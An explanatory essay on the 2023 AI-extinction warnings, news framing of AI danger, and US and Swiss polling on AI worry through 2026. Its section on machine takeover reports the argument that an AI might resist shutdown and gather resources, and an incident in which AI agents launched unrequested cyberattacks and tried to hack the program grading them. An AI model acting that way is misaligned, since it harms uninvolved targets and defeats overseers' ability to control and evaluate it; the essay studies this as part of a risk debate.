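Despite their quarrel, the two camps wanted some of the same things. The pause letter's demands included watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits and liability for harm, and Bender, Gebru and their colleagues agreed with some of them. Hendrycks listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and argued that governments should deal with these as well as extinction. Governments can do both in principle, but people who read about extinction might lose interest in ordinary harms, a possibility that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi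 later tested in experiments.

### Would a machine want to take over?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disputed the fourth step. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made the case in a 2019 *Scientific American* article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because humans evolved both, as social animals whose ancestors competed for status, mates and food. Intelligence doesn't produce that drive, they argued, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine, so intelligent machines won't have it.

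Russell argues that a machine could resist being switched off without any drive for survival or power. A machine whose only goal is to fetch the coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently clever one has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire money, computing power and access to other systems, which are useful for nearly any goal. LeCun thought that engineers could deal with this by building in other objectives and constraints. Their disagreement is therefore about whether engineers can specify those constraints well enough, and whether they will find the mistakes before the machine is too capable to correct.

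Nobody could settle this in 2023 because the systems of the time could barely pursue a goal for more than a few minutes. There is more evidence now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, describes an incident in which a group of AI agents from OpenAI carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for on targets unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack into the program that graded their work. Russell's argument predicts this kind of behavior fairly well, and LeCun's point about evolution offers little reassurance, since agents can do damage in pursuit of a good grade. But nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and people regained control. The incident is good evidence that capable systems can pursue goals in ways their makers didn't intend, but much weaker evidence that people would be unable to stop them.

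### Hype, or rules to suit the big companies

When the extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. This suspicion has two versions. One is that a company advertises its product's power by calling it dangerous, since investors may conclude that software capable of ending the world is also useful for business. The other is that large companies want regulation because they can afford lawyers and safety tests, while smaller rivals can't.

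Critics could point to Altman's testimony. A license for powerful models would have applied first to OpenAI, but it would also have hindered anyone trying to catch up. Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". When Altman testified to Congress again two years later, he stressed that poorly considered rules must not slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025). Critics could also point to Musk, who signed the pause letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, in the same month.

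However, the suspicion doesn't fit most of the people involved. Hinton gave up a well-paid job. Bengio, Russell and most of the other academics had no chatbot to sell. The companies also disagreed about what rules they wanted. IBM's witness at the hearing asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Even Altman's fear predates OpenAI, since the remark that Blumenthal quoted comes from a blog post of February 2015, ten months before the company was announced.

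The 2025 hearing shows that executives' enthusiasm for regulation can fade, and it's reasonable to discount what they say about policy. It is weaker evidence about whether the danger is real, because a warning that serves a company's interests can still be correct. People who believe that companies are exaggerating the danger may become angrier with the companies without becoming more afraid of AI.

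### From a pause to "pacing"

No laboratory paused, although pollsters found wide public support for a pause. GPT-4 kept its lead for the rest of 2023 because rivals were still catching up.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made another appeal, a short *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all intellectual tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The demand was tougher than the one in 2023 because it had no end date and gave the public something like a veto. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, along with less likely supporters such as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not.

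Then, in September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, as I. J. Good had predicted in 1965. And the incident with OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable group with similar faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He proposed a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global arrangement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step.

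Amodei still thinks that a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He argues that developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their safety to learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it doesn't really answer the pause letter. Its signatories also wanted the six months for setting up regulators, audits and liability rules, which legislators can start on before a dangerous model exists. Amodei's position also implies that the danger in 2023 lay in where AI was heading, not in what it could do then, so people who became afraid that year were early but not necessarily wrong.

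The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out on 30 November. In it, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he proposes laws that would, among other things, limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and to work on its alignment, which means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the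 frontier before using it to research how to make future models more capable.

After the first essay, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and Musk and Hassabis were supportive. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the plan as a way to hold China back, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Some people again suspected marketing, since Anthropic was about to go public. Others thought the plan did far too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself.

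Anthropic's six-week delay is the first case, among these warnings, of a leading developer publicly holding back a training run to gain time for safety, and Anthropic gave something up to do it. But only one company has made this decision, and the others can keep training in the meantime.

### What the news carried

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. The articles span the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after, up to 31 May 2023. They cover the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the Senate hearing, but only about a day of reactions to the extinction statement.

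Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label every sentence about AI with the "frames" it contained. A frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, together with the roles in it. For example, the word "warning" in "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" calls up the frame *Warning*, with artists as the speaker. The researchers picked out the frames related to danger, including risk, crime, weapons and deception, and compared how often they occurred. They also had two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period, and judge where the danger came from. The ranges in the last two rows below give the two readers' separate results.

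| Measure | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Mentions of AI per article | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of danger | 31 to 35% | 64 to 67.5% |
| Danger sentences about a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13 to 16% | 28 to 30.5% |

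The tone clearly darkened. The *Warning* frame became three times as common relative to other frames, and AI went from being the danger in about a third of danger sentences to about two thirds. But the biggest change by far was in the amount of coverage. Multiplying the number of articles by the share with a danger frame gives:

before: 132 × 0.377 ≈ 50 articles a month

after: 842 × 0.448 ≈ 377 articles a month

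after, if the share had stayed the same: 842 × 0.377 ≈ 317 articles a month

About 267 (82%) of the 327 extra articles a month that touched on danger would have appeared even if journalists had covered AI in the same way as before, only more often. Readers in the spring of 2023 therefore came across more alarming stories about AI mainly because overall coverage of AI had grown.

Even the increase in the share of such articles may partly reflect how Ryazanov and colleagues collected them. Articles after the launch mention AI more often, so they have more chances to contain a danger frame. The mix of news sites also changed. For example, only about 1% of the Fox News articles date from before ChatGPT. The researchers also found the articles through Google, which may favor recent ones. The change in the sentences that people read is harder to explain this way, because it concerns what journalists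 wrote about AI when they were already writing about danger.

Ryazanov and colleagues attribute that change largely to specific abuses of AI, such as fraud, cheating in exams and more convincing scam emails, which have little to do with extinction. The share of vague threats from AI also roughly doubled. These would include much of the talk about losing control, but "AI risks" without further detail could mean almost anything.

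Swedish opinion pages show a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the debate sections of leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. The central argument concerned a concrete risk in the near future in 31 of them, a long-term or hypothetical risk such as human extinction in 11, and no risk at all in 32. Articles of all kinds became more frequent from January 2023, but those about short-term risks increased more than those about long-term ones. In these newspapers, warnings of extinction weren't crowding out discussion of present harms, as the DAIR critics feared they would.

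Academics alone wrote eight of the eleven long-term articles and co-wrote another two with people from industry, while politicians wrote none. Computer scientists wrote 15 articles, none of which had extinction as its main point, and one mathematician wrote four. With numbers this small, one determined professor can noticeably change a country's debate. Sorting the articles also required judgment, and the three readers divided them up, so only one person sorted most of them.

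Most of the Swedish articles about the long term that Bruinsma and colleagues labeled as mainly about risk argued that AI was developing too fast and could soon match human intelligence. One of them, which accused the leading companies of playing Russian roulette, appeared on 18 February 2023, more than a month before the pause letter. Some of the people warning about AI were evidently reacting to ChatGPT itself and not just to one another.

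### From coverage to readers

Agenda-setting is the older of two well-known theories of how news coverage affects what people worry about. In a 1972 study of undecided voters in the 1968 American presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found that the issues voters considered important closely matched those the media covered most. They concluded that news coverage has more influence on which issues people think about than on their opinions about those issues. Bruinsma and colleagues cite later Swedish research in which issues that got more coverage in traditional media came to seem more important to the public, while issues with little coverage showed no such effect. They also cite American scholars who doubt that the theory still holds when people choose sources that suit their existing views.

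Agenda-setting theory predicts that a sixfold increase in articles would make people start to see AI as an important issue, but not that they would dislike it, let alone fear losing control of it.

Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework in 1988 to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to risks that experts consider minor and ignores ones that experts consider serious. In their account, news of a hazard passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, politicians, campaign groups and friends. Each station passes on some details, drops others and adds an interpretation, which can make the risk seem larger or smaller. People may respond by demanding laws or avoiding a product, and those reactions become news as well. Kasperson and colleagues thought that a message was more likely to be amplified if there was a lot of it, if experts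 disagreed about it, if it was dramatic and if it had strong symbolic associations.

The warnings of 2023 had all four qualities. Coverage had multiplied, Turing Award winners were contradicting each other in public, a "godfather" of AI had expressed regret over his life's work, and decades of films had supplied the symbols. If the theory is right, LeCun's rebuttals may even have added to the worry, because people who see experts arguing about extinction may conclude that it is a real possibility. However, the theory fits nearly any outcome. If the public had been unconcerned, one could have said that the stations had dampened the signal, and Kasperson's framework gives no firm rule for predicting whether a signal will be amplified or dampened.

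Article counts alone can't show how the warnings reached the public. A count of articles with a danger frame can include those that dismiss the danger as well as those that spread it. It also gives a story that millions of people read the same weight as one that hardly anyone opened. The sample of Ryazanov and colleagues had 377 articles a month across 18 sites, or about 21 per site, so a casual visitor could easily have missed most of them, although the sample surely left some articles out. People also hear about AI from colleagues, social media and their own use of chatbots, which a newspaper archive doesn't record.

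Readers also influence newsrooms. Google searches for AI surged at the same time as the articles, and editors tend to commission more of what people are already looking up. The alarming stories could therefore have been a response to public unease after people tried ChatGPT, rather than its cause. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim even that ChatGPT's launch caused the change in coverage, and they have no data on what readers felt.

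## How much general worry about AI rose after ChatGPT

A newspaper archive can't show whether readers became more worried, but a repeated survey can. The best-known American series comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization. Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives six years of answers:

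| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew surveyed 11,004 people in mid-December 2022 and 11,201 around the beginning of August 2023. Concern rose by 14 percentage points in the seven and a half months between the surveys, after rising by one point in the previous thirteen months.

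The December survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's launch, so it doesn't strictly measure attitudes before the launch. ChatGPT had passed a million users by then, but they were spread worldwide, and *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) found that American attitudes were about the same as in November 2021. If a few early users were already worried in December, the full rise was slightly larger than 14 points. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" rather than "artificial intelligence", but the change in wording doesn't seem to have made much difference.

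Chance can't explain the jump. With weighting, the margin of error in December was 1.4 points, according to Kennedy and colleagues. If the August margin was about the same, the margin for the change is:

√(1.4² + 1.4²) ≈ 2.0 points

The rise was seven times as large. Pew recruits its panel at random, now by mail, and gives a tablet to members without internet access. Still, the overall response rate in December was 4%, counting people who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out. People who stay in a survey panel may well differ from those who don't, but they would differ in both surveys, so this affects the measured level of concern more than the change.

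Most of the net change came from the share who felt equally concerned and excited, which fell by 10 points. The share who were more excited fell by 5. Pew asks people to compare the two feelings, not to say how strong either one is. Someone whose excitement faded while their concern stayed the same would move from "equally concerned and excited" to "more concerned than excited" without becoming more afraid.

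### Hearing more about AI

AI also became more familiar between the two surveys. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about it rose from 26% to 33%, while the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 10%. An obvious explanation for the rise in concern is that people who know about AI worry about it, and that more people now knew about it. But in December the people who had heard a lot were less worried than those who had heard a little. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports how concern changed in each group:

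| Had heard about AI | Share of adults, December 2022 | Share of adults, August 2023 | More concerned, December 2022 | More concerned, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 26% | 33% | 31% | 47% |
| A little | 59% | 56% | 39% | 58% |

These figures make it possible to separate the effect of a changing mix of people from the effect of changing opinions. Among people who had heard anything at all about AI, those who had heard a lot made up 26 / 85, or 30.6%, in December and 33 / 89, or 37.1%, in August. If both groups had kept their December opinions, the new mix would have changed concern by:

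(0.371 − 0.306) × (31 − 39) ≈ −0.5 points

The changes within the groups, 16 points and 19 points, contributed:

0.371 × 16 + 0.629 × 19 ≈ +17.9 points

Together these add up to the total rise of about 17.4 points among people who had heard of AI. Greater familiarity alone would have made the public very slightly less worried. Concern rose because people in August were more worried about AI than equally familiar people had been in December.

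Some people also moved between the groups, but this makes little difference unless they were unusually worried. If the newcomers to the "a lot" group had still held the typical December opinions of the "a little" group, concern in the "a lot" group would have risen from 31% to about 33% instead of 47%.

Concern rose more in both groups than in the population as a whole, so it must have risen less, or even fallen, among people who had heard nothing. That group is too small, and the published percentages too rounded, to tell which. The difference fits the idea that something people heard in 2023 worried them, but people who heard nothing about AI that year were probably unusual in other ways too.

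### Level since 2023

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same share as in August 2023. The one- or two-point changes in between are within the margin of error. But Democrats and adults under 30 became more worried, while Republicans became less so.

Meanwhile, time horizons grew about 180-fold between GPT-4, the leading model of August 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. General worry jumped once and then stopped rising, which fits a reaction to people's first encounter with capable AI, or to the alarm surrounding it, better than a reaction to the rate of improvement.

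The main weakness of this argument is that Pew's question can't detect much of an increase in worry among people who are already worried. Someone who chose "more concerned than excited" in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 gives the same answer both times. Worry about jobs did keep growing, with the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rising from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, while the figure for general concern moved by one point. The plateau is good evidence that the number of worried people stopped growing, but much weaker evidence that those people didn't become more worried.

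### Swiss views on letting AI decide

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) found a change in Switzerland over roughly the same period, using quite different questions. A polling company surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. It set quotas for age, gender and language region, and weighted the answers to match the Swiss population. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it.

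Respondents considered seven decisions that an AI system might make:

- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting an insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing whom to interview for a job
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

For each one they rated how acceptable an AI decision would be, on a five-point scale, and chose the best way to divide the work between people and AI. Averaged over all seven, the answers to the second question were:

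| Who should decide? | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a person checking | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A person, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A person alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Most people still wanted some combination of human and machine, but the share who wanted AI kept out altogether grew by about two fifths. On acceptability, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1% and the share answering "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.1% to 10.5%, while the milder answers hardly changed. The two negative answers combined rose from 47% to 52%, so part of the change was mild opposition hardening.

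The share of people who called an AI decision definitely acceptable fell for all seven decisions. The drop in average acceptance was statistically significant for at least four of them (Baumann and colleagues give both four and five), and the rise in demand for human control was significant for five. On a four-point scale where higher numbers mean more human control, the average rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans. Hiring was a partial exception, because slightly more people than before were willing to let AI choose candidates if a person checked the result.

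Baumann and colleagues told respondents to think of AI systems already in use, such as Alexa and self-driving cars, and their obvious further developments. They excluded "unrealistic" systems that surpass human intelligence, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. This makes it less likely that the answers changed only because people had begun to picture something else when they heard "AI", although the researchers can't be sure that everyone followed the instruction. It also means the study provides little evidence about attitudes to runaway systems.

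None of the seven decisions requires a chatbot, and there's no obvious reason why ChatGPT would have made insurance-pricing software worse. People may have transferred a general unease about AI to systems that hadn't changed. Or they may have learned that AI is unreliable. Baumann and colleagues point to news stories about bias and about chatbots that confidently made things up, and someone who had read these might sensibly hesitate to let AI make a diagnosis. That concern is nearly the opposite of fearing that AI is becoming too capable.

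### The AIMS survey

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked more directly about threat, though its main subject is whether people think AI systems could be sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences such as happiness and suffering. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report on 1,232 Americans surveyed in November and December 2021 and 1,169 surveyed in April and May 2023. They recruited both samples from commercial survey panels and balanced them to match the census.

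Agreement that AI may be harmful to "me personally" rose from 50.7% to 58.7%, to people in the United States from 64.5% to 70.4%, and to future generations from 69.2% to 74.7%. All three increases exceed the roughly 4-point margin for a change between samples of this size, and Anthis and colleagues found them statistically significant. They are smaller than the increase Pew found, perhaps because so many people already agreed in 2021 (it's easy to accept that something "may" be harmful), or because most of the interviews took place before the extinction statement.

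Evidence that people became more supportive of bans is weaker. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 57.7% to 61.5%, a change that is narrowly statistically significant by itself. But comparing answers to dozens of questions will turn up some changes by chance, and after Anthis and colleagues corrected for this, the rise narrowly missed significance. They report no significant change in support for bans on robot-human hybrids or on people enhanced with AI. Their summary nevertheless says that people became more opposed to building digital minds.

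Support for slowing AI down was high in 2023, but the AIMS data don't show whether it had risen, because Anthis and colleagues first asked about it in a supplementary survey of 1,099 people between May and July that year. In that survey, 71.0% agreed that they supported government regulation that slows AI development, but only 48.9% said that AI development was too fast, so some people supported slowing it without calling it too fast. One likely reason is that many people tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement. This tendency probably inflates the threat figures too, but it should have done so about equally in both years, so it doesn't explain why they rose.

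People also seemed to expect sentient AI sooner. In 2023, 20% said it already existed, 10% said it never would, and the median forecast was five years. These answers differed significantly from those in 2021, but Anthis and colleagues had changed the wording of the question and advise caution. On a different question, respondents' average estimate of the chance of sentient AI within 100 years also rose, reaching 64% in 2023.

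The exact dates probably mean little. In the supplementary survey, the median forecast was two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for human-level AI, although researchers often use the two terms almost interchangeably. Respondents apparently had the impression that something big was coming soon, without a clear idea of what it was.

### Evidence of continuing support

The public looks much friendlier to AI in other measurements. The sociologist Jason Jones has tracked American support for developing AI since 2020, at first with weekly surveys. Average support was never below 4, the neutral midpoint of his 1-to-7 scale, in 82 weeks, and in April 2022 it was 4.48.

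Jones later automated the process. Since 18 April 2024, a computer program has recruited 11 people a day through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, and asked how strongly they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports answers from 8,551 people up to the end of May 2026. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support was +0.99 in the first 30 days and +0.46 in the last 30. Each average comes from about 330 people, so the second decimal place means little, but a fall of half a point is too large to be explained by chance.

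Jones found that two straight lines fit the data better than one. In that fit, support rose by about 0.4 points a year until April 2025, then fell by about 1 point a year. Jones predicted that the average would reach roughly zero in December 2026 if the decline continued.

Jones's data don't contradict the jump Pew found in 2023 because they don't cover that period. The weekly surveys ended in April 2022 and the daily ones began two years later. The two series also can't show whether support was higher after ChatGPT than before it, since the wording changed and Prolific is an opt-in panel. The recent decline suggests that opinion kept worsening after Pew's figure leveled off. An average on a seven-point scale can reflect a supporter becoming lukewarm, a change that Pew's three answer options often miss.

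Jones concludes that rapid AI development hasn't yet made people want to pause it, but the survey question didn't mention a pause. When Anthis and colleagues asked in 2023 about a six-month pause, 69% supported it. Jones's question and the AIMS question on regulation are also both easy to agree with. Most AIMS respondents agreed that they supported regulation to slow AI development, while Jones's respondents agreed on average that they supported developing it further.

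Posts about generative AI on Twitter, now called X, were also generally positive, especially when people were just playing with ChatGPT. Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, analyzed about 3 million English-language posts that named generative AI tools, after removing almost 900,000 by accounts that behaved like bots. People in occupations more exposed to AI tended to be more positive. Illustrators were an exception, mainly because developers had used artists' work to build image generators.

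These posts come from people who wrote about a particular AI product, some of whom had something to sell. In Miyazaki and colleagues' analysis of posts about AI in general, cryptocurrency was the topic that grew most after ChatGPT's launch and had the most positive tone. The data also end on 26 March 2023, before almost all of that spring's famous warnings. The posts are decent evidence that many early users enjoyed generative AI, and that a first encounter with a chatbot didn't necessarily frighten people. We can infer very little from them about the majority of Americans, who hadn't tried ChatGPT.

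### Using AI and worrying about it

Support for AI and worry about it can rise together because people can want a technology that worries them. Pew asks about the balance of a person's feelings, while Jones's question is closer to whether AI development should continue.

Jones's data give some idea of how people combine the two. Even respondents who thought that "you can't be too careful" in dealing with others supported AI development on average (+0.89, compared with +1.11 among more trusting people). Willingness to take risks mattered much more. Each extra point on a scale from 0 to 10 went with 0.2 points more support, so someone at the top of the scale would typically be about 2 points more supportive than someone at the bottom. We would expect this if many supporters also regard AI as risky but think the gamble is worth taking. Jones suggests that distrustful people may start out uncomfortable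 with AI and then decide that the benefits outweigh their concerns, but hasn't tested this.

Many people find AI useful but expect it to harm society. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT, up from 18% in 2023, though Pew changed the question slightly in 2026. Some 30% said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said they hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. People were less gloomy about AI's effect on themselves, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. People who use chatbots also don't necessarily approve of them, since an employee may feel forced to use one by a boss or by competition.

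Opinions also depend on what the AI is doing. In August 2023, when concern had just jumped, 49% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI helped more than it hurt when people looked for products and services online, and 15% said it hurt more. On keeping personal information private, 10% said it helped more and 53% said it hurt more. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that people were willing to let AI handle a range of medical and administrative tasks if a person reviewed the work. But 60% were uncomfortable with its use for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice as many as were comfortable.

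Anthis and colleagues found that Americans felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021, but also felt more moral concern for the AI systems themselves, including companion robots and personal assistants. People seem to have started taking AI more seriously in general, both as a possible threat and as something they might harm.

### What might have caused the rise

A before-and-after comparison doesn't show which events changed people's opinions. Between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, millions of people tried a chatbot, fake images spread, famous scientists warned of extinction, and news coverage of AI multiplied. Any of these, alone or together, might have produced the 14-point rise. In the Swiss study, events unrelated to AI could also have contributed. For example, Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, collapsed in March 2023, which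 might have made people warier of automated loan decisions.

More frequent surveys would have helped identify the cause of the rise. If concern had jumped in the week after GPT-4's release, the new model would be a plausible cause, whereas a jump in May would make Hinton's warning or the Senate hearing more likely. Pew has no reading between December and August. Jones's daily survey could have shown when the jump happened, but it started about eight months too late.

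Even daily data only narrow the possibilities. Jones dates the later turning point in support to 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days, so the 95% range extends more than five weeks on either side. Many events in AI and American politics fell within those ten or eleven weeks.

Another approach is to compare groups that had access to the same technology but differed in other ways. Switzerland's language regions come close to this, because people in all of them could use the same chatbots but mostly followed different news media. Baumann and colleagues asked who should decide whether to end a patient's therapy. Among French speakers, the share who wanted a person to decide without any AI rose from 30.2% to 56.5%. Among German speakers it rose only from 28.4% to 31.6%. The difference between the two changes is:

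(56.5 − 30.2) − (31.6 − 28.4) ≈ 23 points

Improvements in AI were available to everyone, so they can't explain this gap unless French speakers reacted to them very differently. Baumann and colleagues suspect that news coverage differed between the regions, but they didn't analyze its content. This example is also unusually stark. French speakers' demand for human control over hiring decisions hardly changed, so an explanation based on news coverage would have to account for why they turned against AI in hospitals but not in hiring.

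## Two beliefs within the worry: AI is moving too fast, and AI could escape human control

The general worry that Pew measures can include the narrower beliefs that AI is moving too fast and that it could escape human control. Journalists often report these beliefs together as signs of the same alarm, but many people hold only the first.

The share of people who hold each belief can differ widely. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist*, conducted between 29 May and 1 June 2026, 65% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly. Only 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, a claim that YouGov took from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and presented without naming him. So at least 43% of Americans (65 − 22) thought AI was advancing too quickly but did not accept Yudkowsky's claim.

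That claim is extreme, and a milder statement about losing control would have narrowed the gap. But people can also object to the speed of AI without being impressed by its abilities. In the same poll, 43% said AI thinks and reasons worse than humans, 21% said about the same, and 17% said better.

### How many people think AI is moving too fast

In July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a new think tank that favors a cautious approach to AI. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 72% preferred slowing down AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up.

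Most later polls asked instead whether AI is moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports answers from February 2026. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 members of online panels in March. Early in the year, Fox News asked voters about the use of AI rather than its development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC.

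| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, early in the year | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | about 4% |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research, March | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May to 1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | about 12% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% |

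The last column explains some of the differences. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Leaving them out gives a much larger majority:

63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 63 / 84 = 75%

The same calculation raises Blue Rose's figure from 57% to 67% and YouGov's from 65% to 74%. A journalist could report that 63% or 75% of surveyed Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, depending on whether the percentage includes people who answered "not sure".

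The calculation assumes that undecided people would split like everyone else if they had to choose, but AP-NORC's result suggests they wouldn't. Nearly everyone in that poll picked one of the three main answers, yet 64% said "too fast", not 75%. "About right" was 8 points higher than in Pew's poll and "too slow" 6 points higher, which together nearly match the 16% who were undecided in Pew's poll. The polls were seven months apart and worded differently, so the match may be partly luck. But it looks as though most undecided people wouldn't say that AI is moving too fast if they had to choose. If so, 75% overestimates the share of Americans who would say "too fast" without a "not sure" option.

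Small changes in wording matter too. When YouGov asked Americans a similar question three weeks before its late May poll, 71% said AI was moving too fast, 6 points more than in the late May poll. A poll for Politico in April found only 44%, although this was still the most common answer, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). Opinion is unlikely to have fallen by nearly 20 points between February and April and then recovered by May. The Politico poll probably used different answer options or reached different kinds of people.

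These problems make it hard to say whether more people object to the pace of AI now than in 2023. All the 2026 figures are lower than the 72% in the AI Policy Institute's poll, and nearly all are higher than the 48.9% who called AI development too fast in the AIMS supplement that same summer. The institute asked what should happen and made it easy for people who were only slightly uneasy to say so, while the AIMS researchers asked people to judge the current pace. Comparing the 2026 figures with either poll therefore mixes any change in opinion with a change in the question. A majority probably thinks AI is moving too fast in 2026, but the polls don't establish a trend.

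In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023. People who doubt that ability have a reason to find almost any pace of AI development too fast.

"Too fast" is also a judgment about what society can handle, not a measurement of speed. A question in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was more directly about speed. In March 2026, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast. Even professional forecasters have badly underestimated AI, so it's striking that nearly half the public said it had not outpaced their expectations. Many of them probably had no particular expectation.

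### Slowing AI is more popular than stopping it

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from mid-September 2026. People wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the United States needed to develop AI to stay competitive, and to do so faster than China. They also expected AI to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs.

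Wanting AI to go slower is compatible with wanting to beat China, since a country can slow down and stay ahead if its rival slows down too. But an American government that acted on both answers would have to get China to cooperate. A question that asks only about pace hides this difficulty because it leaves out the possible drawbacks of slowing down.

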